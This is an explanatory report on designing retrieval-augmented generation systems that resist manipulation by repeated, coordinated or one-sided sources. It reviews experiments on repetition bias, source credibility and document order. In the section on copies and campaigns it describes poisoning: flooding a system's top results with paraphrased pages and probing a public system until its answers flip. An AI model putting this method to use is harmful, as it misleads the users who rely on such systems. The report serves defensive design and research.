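# Designing retrieval-augmented generation systems to resist manipulation by repeated or biased sources

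## How a system turns many documents into one answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents related to a question, places them in a language model's input beside the question, and has the model write an answer from them. The retriever is the component that finds and ranks the documents, and the generator is the language model that writes the answer. Designers use RAG because a model's own knowledge goes out of date and because an answer built on documents can cite them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes of this kind (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *DRAGged into Conflicts*), and many organisations run similar systems over their own files.

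The system's answer depends on which documents reach the generator and how many of them make the same claim. Someone who can publish pages can therefore influence the answer without changing the software. How much influence they have depends on engineering choices, most of which designers make to improve relevance or speed.

### An example question and the evidence behind it

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collects 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions to study how models handle groups of conflicting documents. One of them, "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", is a good example for walking through the pipeline because many web pages about it draw on only a handful of experiments.

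Many of the pages that answer "yes" go back to a single experiment. In *Post-study caffeine administration enhances memory consolidation in humans*, Borota, Murray and colleagues (2014) showed pictures of objects to people who consumed little caffeine, then gave them either 200 mg of caffeine or a placebo, and tested them a day later. The caffeine group was better at noticing when a new picture was similar but not identical to one from the day before. That comparison included 44 people, and its p-value was 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ordinary recognition memory did not differ between the groups.

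Later attempts to find the effect failed. *The impact of post-study caffeine treatment on memory consolidation* (Perry, 2019) repeated the experiment directly and found no effect on memory. *The enhancing effect of 200 mg caffeine on mnemonic discrimination* (Aust and Stahl, 2020), which did not restrict participants' usual caffeine intake, also found no effect, and its data ruled out a medium or large benefit. *Caffeine Enhances Memory Performance in Young Adults* (Sherman, Buckley and colleagues, 2016) provides some separate support, finding that caffeinated coffee improved students' explicit memory in the early morning but not in the afternoon.

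The press coverage looks different. UC Irvine's *Caffeine consumption enhances memory, UCI neurobiologist finds* (2014) and a release from Johns Hopkins, where the team ran the trial, both announced the Borota result. SciTechDaily and Neuroscience News reprinted the Johns Hopkins release. Bushwick's *Caffeine Perks Up Memory* described the study in its own words and gave the number of volunteers as 160, the number who enrolled. Within days some outlets were recommending a double espresso after revision, an exaggeration that Practical Ethics' *One cup of joe and your brain is ready to go* (2014) criticised.

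### From the collection to the prompt

The system indexes documents before anyone asks a question. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, software reduces web pages and PDFs to plain text, cuts the text into passages ("chunks"), and stores each passage in two searchable forms. A keyword index is used to find exact terms. An embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the passage, is used to find passages with similar meaning. Unless the designer adds a check for copies, a crawler that finds both reprints of the Johns Hopkins release will store both. The collection can also be one-sided from the start. For example, a collection assembled in 2015 could hold all the press coverage and neither of the failed replications. In the extreme case, called a data void, so little exists on a question that one or two pages are all the evidence.

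Splitting pages into passages can also create repetition, because designers often let neighbouring passages overlap so that no sentence loses its context. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference gives a default of 800 tokens (word pieces) per passage with an overlap of 400. With those settings, everything in a long page except its first and last 400 tokens appears in two passages, so the same paragraph about caffeine can turn up twice in the results. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses passages without overlap to avoid this repetition. Naphade avoids it by keeping only the best-matching paragraph of each page.

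The system then needs a search phrase, and its wording can slant the results. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked people to write a search term for learning about caffeine and health, and a rater judged 25% of the terms to lean towards one side. According to Scientific American, one participant typed "caffeine negative effects" while others typed "benefits of caffeine". When the researchers assigned the phrase at random and had people read the Google results, those who searched for benefits rated caffeine 5.06 on a seven-point scale, against 3.51 for those who searched for risks and 4.43 for those whose phrase covered both. These were human readers, but a generator that receives the same results starts from the same slanted evidence. In a further experiment, people who got results for a two-sided phrase found them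 no less useful or relevant, so widening the search seems to have little downside.

The system may also write search phrases itself. Google's AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and runs many searches, according to Google's *Introducing AI Mode in the UK*. These searches can bring in a side that a single search would miss, but they can also return the same press release several times under different subtopics. For the caffeine question, Naphade searched for both the claim and its denial and took the top ten results for each.

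The retriever next compares the question with every passage. It turns the question into an embedding *q* and scores each passage embedding *d* by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A passage's score is highest when its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, points in the same direction as the query's. An exact copy of a passage gets the same score as the original. Near-duplicates, which repeat a document with small changes or in other words, get similar scores. If all embeddings have length 1, the scores of *d* and *d′* differ by at most the distance between them, ‖d − d′‖. Copies therefore tend to be retrieved together. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) describes the general pattern that passages close together in the embedding space are more likely to be retrieved together. Rewording does not break up the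 group because, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, embedding search finds similar passages even when they share few or no keywords with the query.

Most systems narrow the results in stages. The retriever returns a pool of candidates, a second model (the reranker) may rescore them, and the k best (the top-k) go to the generator. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) describes pools of 100 or more. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, retrieve 50 documents, treat the first 20 as the main pool and pass on 5. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, which the company scheduled for closure in August 2026, passed on up to 20 passages. A reranker that scores only relevance offers little protection against repetition, because the fourth copy of a relevant passage is as relevant as the first.

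Suppose the caffeine question produces this top-k:

| Place | Document | Stance | Where its evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UC Irvine | Supports | Borota experiment |
| 2 | Neuroscience News | Supports | Borota experiment |
| 3 | SciTechDaily | Supports | Borota experiment |
| 4 | Bushwick | Supports | Borota experiment |
| 5 | Perry | Opposes | Perry's own experiments |

Four documents support the claim and one opposes it, but all four take the claim from a single measurement, so the count by origin is one to one. The replication by Aust and Stahl would have made it one to two, but the other documents left no room for it. Common origins are harder to find than copied text. Bushwick's version shares hardly any sentences with the releases, so a check for matching text would probably count it as separate evidence, an error known as a false split. Perry's abstract describes the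 Borota procedure at length, so a crude similarity check might group it with the press coverage. That would be a false merge, in which documents of several origins count as one.

The system now joins the chosen passages into a prompt. Naphade labelled them "Document 1", "Document 2" and so on, cut each to about 400 words, and deliberately left out web addresses and dates. If a generator received the table's five documents in this form, no label would show that four of them report the same experiment. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) argue in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that every choice about how to split pages, handle syndicated copies and lay out records is implicitly a rule for weighting evidence.

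Finally, the generator writes the answer. It usually has a prior answer, the one it would give without any documents, which the documents may or may not change. Controlled experiments have found that models tend to favour a claim because it appears more often (repetition bias) and that a document's influence can depend on its place in the input (position bias, or a primacy effect when what comes first has more influence).

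### Copies, campaigns and one-sided truths

The caffeine coverage was duplicated with no intention of influencing a language model. Universities issue press releases and news sites reprint them, but the copies can still take up a disproportionate share of the top-k results.

People can also produce the same pattern deliberately by coordinating repetition. For example, a seller of caffeine tablets might commission twenty articles for twenty websites, each making the same claim in different words. The rewording defeats any check that looks only for copied text. The articles don't need to contain good evidence either. Naphade concludes that a manipulator only has to fill the generator's input with paraphrases of the target claim.

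Evidence can also be true but one-sided. Yang and colleagues study factually correct documents that argue for only one position on a disputed issue. They added such documents to a collection and had two people check a sample of 252. After a review of doubtful cases, the checkers judged that every document in the sample made verifiable claims and took a clear side. For caffeine, the equivalent would be a set of original, accurate articles about the Borota and Sherman results that never mention a failed replication. Fact-checking would not remove these articles, and deleting copies would not help much if each article makes a different argument.

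These cases can overlap, and a designer often cannot tell an honest enthusiast from a paid one. Researchers usually assume that a manipulator can add documents, by publishing pages that a crawler will collect or by uploading files to a shared collection, but cannot change the retriever or the generator. Adding documents to change a system's answers is called poisoning. If the system is public, the manipulator can presumably also ask it questions and revise the pages until the answers change.

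### What a good answer would be

Cattan and colleagues define how a system should answer according to how the retrieved documents relate to each other. If the documents agree, the answer should be direct. If they give different but compatible answers, it should combine them. If opinions or research findings conflict, it should describe the disagreement neutrally. It should prefer newer information to outdated information and disregard misinformation. In their 458 test questions, with documents mostly from Google Search, annotators found 115 cases of conflicting opinions or findings and only 5 of misinformation. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't represent the web at large, but they suggest that catching false statements is a small part of what a system must do.

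The caffeine question is a case of conflicting findings. When documents are duplicated innocently, a good system should give the same answer whether its collection holds one copy of the press release or ten. It should also give the same answer whether a coordinated campaign supplies one document or ten, however varied the wording. When the evidence is one-sided, the system should look for the missing side and, if it finds none, say so in the answer.

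A system that aims to be neutral must still decide how much weight each side deserves. An answer that gave the original caffeine result and the failed replications equal weight would seem balanced but overstate the support for the original. A better answer would report the 2014 finding and add that later studies did not reproduce it.

Answer accuracy captures little of this. "Caffeine taken after studying improved memory in a controlled trial" is true, relevant and faithful to its source. Yang and colleagues note that an answer can faithfully restate one-sided documents and still score well on RAGAS, a common set of automatic measures for RAG systems. Attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's intended answer, can be measured only when there is a definite wrong answer, and many disputed questions have none. Yang and colleagues instead mark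 each answer +1 if it supports the proposition, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is neutral, then average over many questions. The average can reveal a systematic lean, but it can't show whether individual answers are balanced, since a hundred answers slanted one way and a hundred slanted the other also average to zero.

### The remedies and the evidence about them

Designers can intervene at almost every step of the pipeline:

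- Grouping identifies documents with a common origin and either drops the extra copies or passes each group to the generator as one piece of evidence.
- Diversification chooses documents that differ from one another as well as being relevant.
- Order control shuffles the documents, or asks the question with several orderings, so that no page gains from its place.
- Stance balancing labels each candidate as supporting, opposing or neutral and gives each stance a set number of places.
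- Source weighting gives some documents more influence than others because of where they come from.
- Training adjusts the generator itself so that it discounts repeated claims.
- Filtering removes suspicious documents before they reach the generator.
- Voting has the generator answer from separate documents or small groups of them, and then combines the answers.

Evidence on these remedies comes from several kinds of study, each with limits. Controlled experiments change only the number, wording or order of the documents, so they can show what causes an answer to change, but they may use document sets that no real search would return. Theoretical work can prove that extra copies add nothing once documents are grouped correctly, but it cannot supply the grouping. Retrieval experiments measure which documents reach the top-k and often stop before the system generates an answer. Trials of defences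 run the whole pipeline on a collection the researchers built, which may be easier or harder than the open web. Attack tests add an adversary, but a defence that withstands the tested attacks may fail against someone who knows how it works. Observations of commercial products cover systems people actually use, but outsiders can rarely inspect the retriever or the prompt, so it is hard to say why a system gave a particular answer.

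## Controlled experiments on repeated documents

In the caffeine example, four of the five documents that reached the generator reported the same experiment. If a generator gives a claim more weight because it is repeated, anyone who can duplicate a page can shift the answer. Otherwise, the extra copies only waste space. Three studies from 2026 tested whether repetition matters by changing how often a claim appears. Two found that it strongly affects models' answers, and one found that it does almost nothing.

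### Paraphrases compared with distinct documents

The caffeine question comes from GroupQA, a dataset that Naphade built. It has 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question, split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". GPT-4o wrote the questions, and two other models labelled each document's stance. Naphade checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 99.

Naphade first recorded each model's prior answer. For 200 randomly chosen questions, the model then received up to ten documents that all contradicted that answer, and Naphade noted whether the answer changed and how many documents it took. The added documents were different web pages in one version of the experiment and rewordings of a single page in the other. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and was instructed to keep the meaning but vary the wording.

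| Model | Answer changed, distinct documents | Answer changed, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models dropped their prior answer more often after paraphrases than after distinct documents, by between 6 and 12 percentage points. Distinct documents changed an answer in fewer documents on average (last two columns), but that average counts only the questions where the answer did change. For Llama-3.1-70B, one or two distinct documents changed more answers than one or two paraphrases, and paraphrases changed more only as their number grew. So a manipulator with room for one page gains little from rewording an existing one, but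 a manipulator who can fill the top-k with rewordings can overturn answers that separate pages would not have changed.

The test's design may explain some of the gap. GroupQA has only four or five documents on each side of an average question, so the distinct documents may have run out before the paraphrases did. A preference for machine-written text could also have helped the paraphrases, but then a single paraphrase should have done better than a single distinct page, and it did worse. More importantly, every document in this test opposed the model's prior answer, whereas real search results seldom all do. In the general setting, with documents on both sides, the models changed their answers on only 10% to 22% of questions.

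Naphade also tested adding documents to a balanced context that already contained one document for each side. The models then changed their answers much less often and needed more documents to do so. For Llama-3.1-70B, further paraphrases lost their effect faster than further distinct documents. The smaller models were less consistent, and paraphrases sometimes still influenced them more than distinct documents did. A single opposing document in the top-k therefore seems to reduce the effect of repetition without eliminating it. Models also kept their prior answer slightly more often when the evidence confirming it came first.

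Asking models to reason through the evidence step by step did not help: in Naphade's test, it changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. However, Naphade made the request after the models had already answered, so the test shows that reasoning after answering doesn't undo the effect of repetition. It is weaker evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

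The other safeguard is to ask the model which document influenced its answer. Naphade had Llama-3.1-70B name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to see which had the largest effect. The model named the right document on 26% of 200 questions. Guessing would succeed roughly one time in nine, so the model's responses carried some information about its own behaviour, but far too little for an audit. Misunderstanding the documents does not explain the low score, since the models detected the conflict in the evidence about 90% of the time and usually assigned each document to the correct side.

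Larger models were somewhat harder to sway. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, Naphade's fitted curve falls from an average shift in probability of about 0.18 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion, with wide variation around it. A model that resists copies may also resist a sound correction, so a smaller shift does not show that it weighs evidence well.

### Repetition compared with source credibility

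GroupQA leaves out web addresses and publishers' names, so it cannot show whether a credible source would outweigh a repeated claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using fictional people, buildings, products and events so that no model had a prior answer. Each test item shows two small tables that describe the same entity but differ in one value, such as a person's nationality, and the model must choose between the two values. The sources are also fictional and include government agencies, local newspapers, social media accounts and named private individuals.

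To measure the effect of a source, the researchers compare the probability of answer A with and without source names on the tables:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to the birth date in one of two tables when neither table names a source. If the probability rises to 60% when that table is attributed to a government registry and the other to a social media account, the score is +10 points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this score over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first table would not be mistaken for a preference between sources.

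All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over a claim without one. When both claims had sources, the models overall preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of them ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This ranking held when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose that option, even though nothing in the tables showed which claim was correct.

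The researchers then set the most trusted kind of source against the least trusted. One table came from a government agency and carried one value. The rival value came from social media, and the researchers strengthened it in three ways:

- Two identical tables, each from a different account.
- Two identical tables, both from the same account.
- One table whose heading listed two accounts.

The average shifts, in points, fit into a grid whose starting point is one table from one account:

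| | Rival claim in one table | Rival claim in two identical tables |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 |
| Two accounts | 6.2 | 33.9 |

A second copy of the table increased the average shift by about 28 to 30 points (across the rows), while a second account that agreed increased it by only about 4 to 6 (down the columns). These differences are approximate because the figures are averages of absolute shifts. When the input contained two copies, every model switched to the social media claim, even if both copies named the same account and so added no new source. When a single table named both accounts in its heading, the models still favored the government's claim.

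Repetition had the strongest effect when neither claim had a named source. Model outputs also favored a repeated claim with no source over a single claim with one. A pipeline that labels its documents only with numbers likewise gives the model claims without source names.

Based on the grid, a system designer might state each claim once and list its sources beside it. In the caffeine example, the generator would receive one entry with the Borota result and the names of the four outlets that carried it. If the finding for tables also holds for prose, that entry would have little more influence than a single article.

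The drawback is that the 6.2-point shift was the models' response to a real majority. Two separate accounts agreed, and putting them in one table removed most of the weight their agreement had when each had its own table. The caffeine question also has a real majority, because Perry failed to find the effect and so did Aust and Stahl in a separate experiment. A system that merged their results into one entry reading "no effect, according to two papers" would lose much of what the second experiment adds. Merging by origin rather than by claim would be better, with one entry for the Borota experiment and one for each replication. The model might then count the replications separately only because they occupy separate entries, but the count would be right. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they split and merged records of fixed text.

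Schuster and colleagues also tested instructions and fine-tuning as remedies, and combining them worked better than instructions alone. Their main experiments have clear limits. The repetition tests made the model choose between two answers and measured the probability of the answer's letter, without having the model reason or write out an answer. The copies were exact, and the two rival claims were designed to be equally plausible, though rival claims on the web often are not.

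### Copies of a fact that nobody disputes

In both studies so far, the documents contradicted either a prior answer or a rival claim. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) removed both conflicts. Its questions concern 100 fictional events, each described in five genres of document: news, social media, corporate text, encyclopaedia entries and blogs. Without documents, the models answered 2% to 4% of the questions correctly. The documents do not contradict one another on the fact in question, and GPT-4o could answer from each one alone.

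Ross and colleagues gave four models between one and five documents per question. The documents were exact copies of one text, paraphrases of it, or texts of different genres about the same fact. These are the shares of correct answers on 1,900 questions:

| Documents in the input | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
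| Five copies of it | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five documents of different genres | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases brought almost no gain, with small exceptions. The smallest model improved by 3 to 4 points with two or three copies and with any number of paraphrases, while the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with five copies than with one document. Documents of different genres helped every model at every number tested. Five such documents produced 17% to 47% more correct answers than five copies, a difference of 12 to 25 percentage points.

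A single paraphrase did 2 to 6 points worse than the original document, presumably because rewording sometimes blurs the fact needed to answer the question. Adding more paraphrases recovered most of the loss. So differently worded versions of one text can supply details that others blur, even if five of them together are no more useful than the original.

Ross and colleagues conclude that diversity of genre itself helps, and that the gain doesn't depend on the added documents containing the answer in plainer words. To check this, they kept only the 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording or anything close to it. On these questions, the 8-billion-parameter model got 42% correct with one document, 43% with five copies, and 65% with five genres.

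The paper's own figures leave room for a simpler explanation, that part of the gain from mixing genres comes from having more chances to include one document that the model reads easily. Genres differed greatly when used alone. Averaged over the models, one encyclopaedia entry led to a correct answer 80% of the time and one social media post 53% of the time. A set that covers all five genres always includes an encyclopaedia entry, whereas five copies of a social media post never do. For Gemma-3-12B, a lone encyclopaedia entry did about as well as all five genres together (82% against 80%, on somewhat different sets of questions). Under either explanation, a designer should fill the top-k with different documents, because extra copies of a good one add nothing.

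### Why the results are compatible

The three studies test different tasks. In GroupQA, the documents must change an answer that the model already leans towards. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, they must outweigh a rival claim. In those by Ross and colleagues, the model only has to find a fact that nothing contradicts. If it misreads the passage, four more copies only repeat the same text, which it may misread again.

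A formula from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, makes the difference easier to see. They tested twelve models in more than ten million trials in which a tool, a user or another outside source proposes an answer. In simplified form, they describe the outcome as:

log-odds after the evidence = w × log-odds before + push from the evidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to its rival's. An ideal reasoner would have w = 1 and keep the full weight of what it already knew. On arithmetic questions, Kawada and Kellis measured values of w between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models dropped much of the weight on their prior answer as soon as any outside answer appeared.

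As an illustration, if a model gives "yes" an 80% probability on the caffeine question and w is 0.4, multiplying by w reduces its log-odds for "yes" from 1.39 to 0.55. An opposing document with a push of 0.4 lowers them to 0.15, or a 54% probability of "yes". A copy that adds only half that push lowers the probability to 49%, and the answer flips. With an invented fact that has no rival, one readable document already puts the right answer far ahead, so any further push from copies doesn't change which answer the model writes.

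This suggests that repetition should matter most when the decision is close, and the models' priors on GroupQA were indeed uncertain. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that copies have much less effect when a model knows a fact well. They showed four models news reports from invented outlets, then asked whether claims were true or false. For lies that contradicted well-known facts, three copies of a report raised the acceptance rates of three of the models from 6% or 7% to between 16% and 31%.

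For lies about invented people, on which the models had no knowledge to draw, acceptance rose much further:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Like the facts in the experiments by Ross and colleagues, these claims faced no competing claims and the models had no prior answer, yet repetition had a very large effect on the two small models. The results probably differ because the experiments asked different questions. Ross and colleagues told models to answer from the documents, which takes the documents' truth for granted, while Metales and colleagues asked whether to believe the claim. Repetition appears to influence whether a model accepts a claim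 but to have little effect on whether it can find one. A RAG system has to decide whether to accept a claim whenever its documents disagree or its instructions tell it to be critical.

A model forced to answer "true" or "false" might rely on repetition only because it cannot express doubt. Metales and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests with "unsure" as an added option. Acceptance was still higher with three copies of a report than with one, rising from 33% to 96% for phi4 and from 11% to 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

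More copies do not always mean more influence. Both small models accepted fewer lies after ten copies than after three. Input length does not explain the drop for phi4, since three copies mixed with seven unrelated reports worked as well as three alone. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) likewise found that repeating an identical assertion made a change of answer inevitable in some cases but never changed the answer in others, however long the repetition continued. Copies also had less effect on small models when they all came from one outlet. In that case, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. This seems to conflict with the finding by Schuster and colleagues that a second copy from the same account works almost as well as a second account, though differences in format and task may explain the discrepancy. A designer can't count on either result for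 an untested model.

### The comparison with the illusory truth effect

Naphade and Schuster and colleagues both compare their results with the illusory truth effect, in which people judge statements they have met before as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements are true. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, gives the usual explanation that a repeated statement is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Knowing that a statement is false gives only limited protection against the effect. Schuster and colleagues also note that repetition can override the credibility of a source in people too.

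In people, the illusory truth effect occurs because an earlier encounter makes a statement feel familiar, whereas a generator receives every copy of the statement at once. The models' behaviour resembles the human effect, but Naphade did not look for the mechanism inside them, so calling the result an illusory truth effect describes the pattern without explaining it.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) stays closer to the human experiments by having models rate new and repeated statements in a simulated social network. Repeated statements might score higher only because models rate anything familiar more favourably. In one model, repetition raised ratings for truth more than those for importance, sentiment or interest, as one would expect from illusory truth. GPT-5-nano was the only model that rated repeated statements no truer than new ones, and it also rated them less interesting.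 This exception suggests that the effect is not inherent to language modelling.

### Tests on newer models

Most models in these experiments are small or were outdated by the end of 2026. Two studies from autumn 2026 include stronger models, and their results differ.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios with conflicting reports, specifying who made an observation and who merely passed it on. They varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence and measured how far each model's choices moved. The shift was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55 for Claude Opus 4.7, 27 for Kimi-K2.6, 18 for Grok 4.3 and less than one for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.4, so this sensitivity does not simply grow with each release. GPT-6 Sol's choices instead followed the sources' past reliability, reversing every time the researchers swapped the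 sources' track records. Telling it that reports had a common origin changed almost nothing, though this is not an error in itself because the scenarios have no single correct answer.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on problems with exact answers. Two sources each send three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and any one report is right 65% of the time. The prompt states which reports share a source and how strongly that source's errors are linked, so the correct weight for three agreeing reports from one source can be calculated. At the two intermediate levels of linkage, the three reports should count as 1.70 and 1.27 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both values almost exactly, without being told to discount any reports.

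Cheaper models from the same companies did not weight the reports correctly. When the three reports were fully dependent and should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.9. One report alone justifies 65% confidence, but a weight of 2.9 corresponds to about 86%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight at the intermediate levels of dependence, so its estimates stayed too close to the starting probability. The difference matters because designers often choose smaller models to reduce the cost of each answer.

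The best models can therefore discount dependent reports correctly when the prompt spells out the dependence in numbers. Retrieved web pages don't include such a statement, so the model would have to work out from the text that four articles describe one experiment. Tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro by Metales and colleagues suggest how that can fail. Without any note about the sources, the model accepted 64% of the lies after a single report, 76% after three identical copies, and all of them after three differently worded reports. A note that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story lowered acceptance to 36%. A note that the identical copies were reprints of a single wire story lowered it to zero, below the rate for a single report. The reprint note also made the model reject every true claim about invented people, so the model seems to have treated the note as a warning against the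 story. A system that labels common origins would need to word the label so that the reports still count as one piece of evidence.

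## Controlled experiments on document order

In the caffeine example, coverage of one experiment filled the first four places in the generator's input, and a failed replication came fifth. The experiments in this section change only the order of the documents. If a generator gives more weight to what comes first, a high-ranking page helps a manipulator both by reaching the generator and by taking the most influential place in its input.

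### A test that mixes order with prior belief

Naphade tested document order on the contested questions in GroupQA. Each model received one document for each side, with the document that agreed with its prior answer placed either first or last. Llama-3.1-70B kept its prior answer 3.5% more often when the agreeing document came first, and the other models generally shifted in the same direction. Naphade calls this a primacy effect and suggests that early text acts as an anchor.

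This result is hard to generalise because Naphade defines order relative to the answer the model already favoured. Suppose a model leans towards "yes" on the caffeine question. Putting a supporting article first might help "yes" because the first document counts for more, whichever side it takes. Or first place might help only documents that confirm the model's leaning, so a manipulator trying to overturn an answer would gain nothing from it. Both explanations fit the 3.5% figure. To tell them apart, researchers would need questions on which the model has no prior answer.

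As with repetition, order probably has more effect on questions where the model is undecided.

### Moving one relevant passage

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, used factual questions with known answers, which let them measure accuracy directly. They placed one relevant passage among distractors, meaning passages that look related to the question but don't contain the answer. To measure how misleading a distractor is, they told the model to answer from that passage alone or decline:

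distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

A weak distractor scores below 0.2 and a hard one above 0.8. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B with the relevant passage in each of five places:

| Other passages in the input | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| One hard distractor in place 3 | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
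| One hard distractor in place 5 | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

With only weak distractors, the model was most accurate when the relevant passage came first or last. The passage's position changed accuracy by just under 4 points, and the largest such difference Cuconasu and colleagues report from their controlled tests is about 5 points. A single hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 or 7 points, more than any move of the relevant passage did. Hard distractors were also more distracting at the beginning or end of the input, where their average distracting effect was 36% to 44%, than in the middle, where it was 28% to 34%.

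Qwen was the most sensitive to document order of the four models tested. The Llama models varied less, perhaps because their developers had trained them to use the middle of the input, or because they could answer many of the questions without the documents. Llama 3.3 70B did so for 92% of the questions from one of the three datasets.

### Rearranging real search results

A real top-k may contain several relevant passages or none, along with several hard distractors. Cuconasu and colleagues therefore retrieved passages from Wikipedia for 1,500 questions and arranged them in five ways. Two of the arrangements used what the controlled tests had revealed about each model: one put the highest-ranked passages in the places where a relevant passage had helped most, and the other put them where a hard distractor had done least harm. Each cell shows accuracy with five passages and then with ten:

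| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 68.5 / 70.2 | 65.8 / 64.5 | 69.1 / 68.5 | 74.3 / 75.1 |
| Best last | 71.3 / 71.0 | 68.0 / 66.5 | 69.6 / 70.8 | 74.4 / 75.0 |
| Random | 71.0 / 71.4 | 66.7 / 65.7 | 69.9 / 70.1 | 74.6 / 75.7 |
| Places that help relevant passages | 71.7 / 71.3 | 67.3 / 65.8 | 69.6 / 68.8 | 74.3 / 76.1 |
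| Places that weaken distractors | 70.8 / 70.3 | 66.2 / 65.7 | 69.3 / 69.0 | 75.5 / 74.3 |

No arrangement in the table differed significantly from random order. When the researchers repeated the test on Qwen with other retrievers, they found one exception. With ten passages from an embedding retriever and no reranker, putting top-ranked passages in the favoured places gave 71.0%, against 68.9% for random order.

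Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the result to retrievers ranking both relevant and misleading passages highly, so an ordering that favors one kind also favors the other. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten passages from an embedding retriever included at least one hard distractor, and better retrievers returned more distracting passages.

Tuning document order to a particular model is therefore probably not worth the effort for factual questions. The finding applies less clearly to contested questions, where relevant documents support both sides and their order might determine which side the answer takes. Liu and colleagues found large order effects in their record-grouping experiments, which the next section covers.

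### Measuring each document's influence

Accuracy does not show which documents an answer came from. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, estimated this with Shapley values, which measure how much a document changes the probability of the answer's words, averaged over the possible combinations of the other documents. With only two documents, A and B, the influence of A on a word is:

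influence of A = ½ [P(A) − P(neither)] + ½ [P(A and B) − P(B)]

Here P(A) is the probability of the word when the model has only document A, and the other terms work the same way.

Randl and colleagues gave three models ten documents in ranked order, and the first documents had the most influence on all three. This could reflect either a primacy effect or relevance, because the retriever had judged the first documents most relevant and the prompt told the models that the documents ran from highest to lowest relevance. When the researchers shuffled the documents, the average influence was about the same in every position. In another test, they put five random documents ahead of the five best retrieved ones, and influence shifted towards the later documents. These models seem to have followed content more than position.

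The documents averaged roughly 50 to 90 words, and the models had 7 to 12 billion parameters. Randl and colleagues suggest that the inputs were short enough for the models to take in completely. Naphade's documents were about 400 words long, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Comparing average accuracy across document orders can miss changes in individual answers. If a system gets 70 of 100 questions right in each of two orders, as many as 60 of its answers could have changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

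In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for these changes using 1,000 questions with five documents each, including one that contained the correct answer. They kept that document in one position and reordered the rest. When it came first, reordering the others produced a wrong answer from Llama 3 8B on 50.8% of questions. When it came fifth, the figure was 84.4%. Qwen3 models followed a similar pattern, and larger ones were somewhat more stable.

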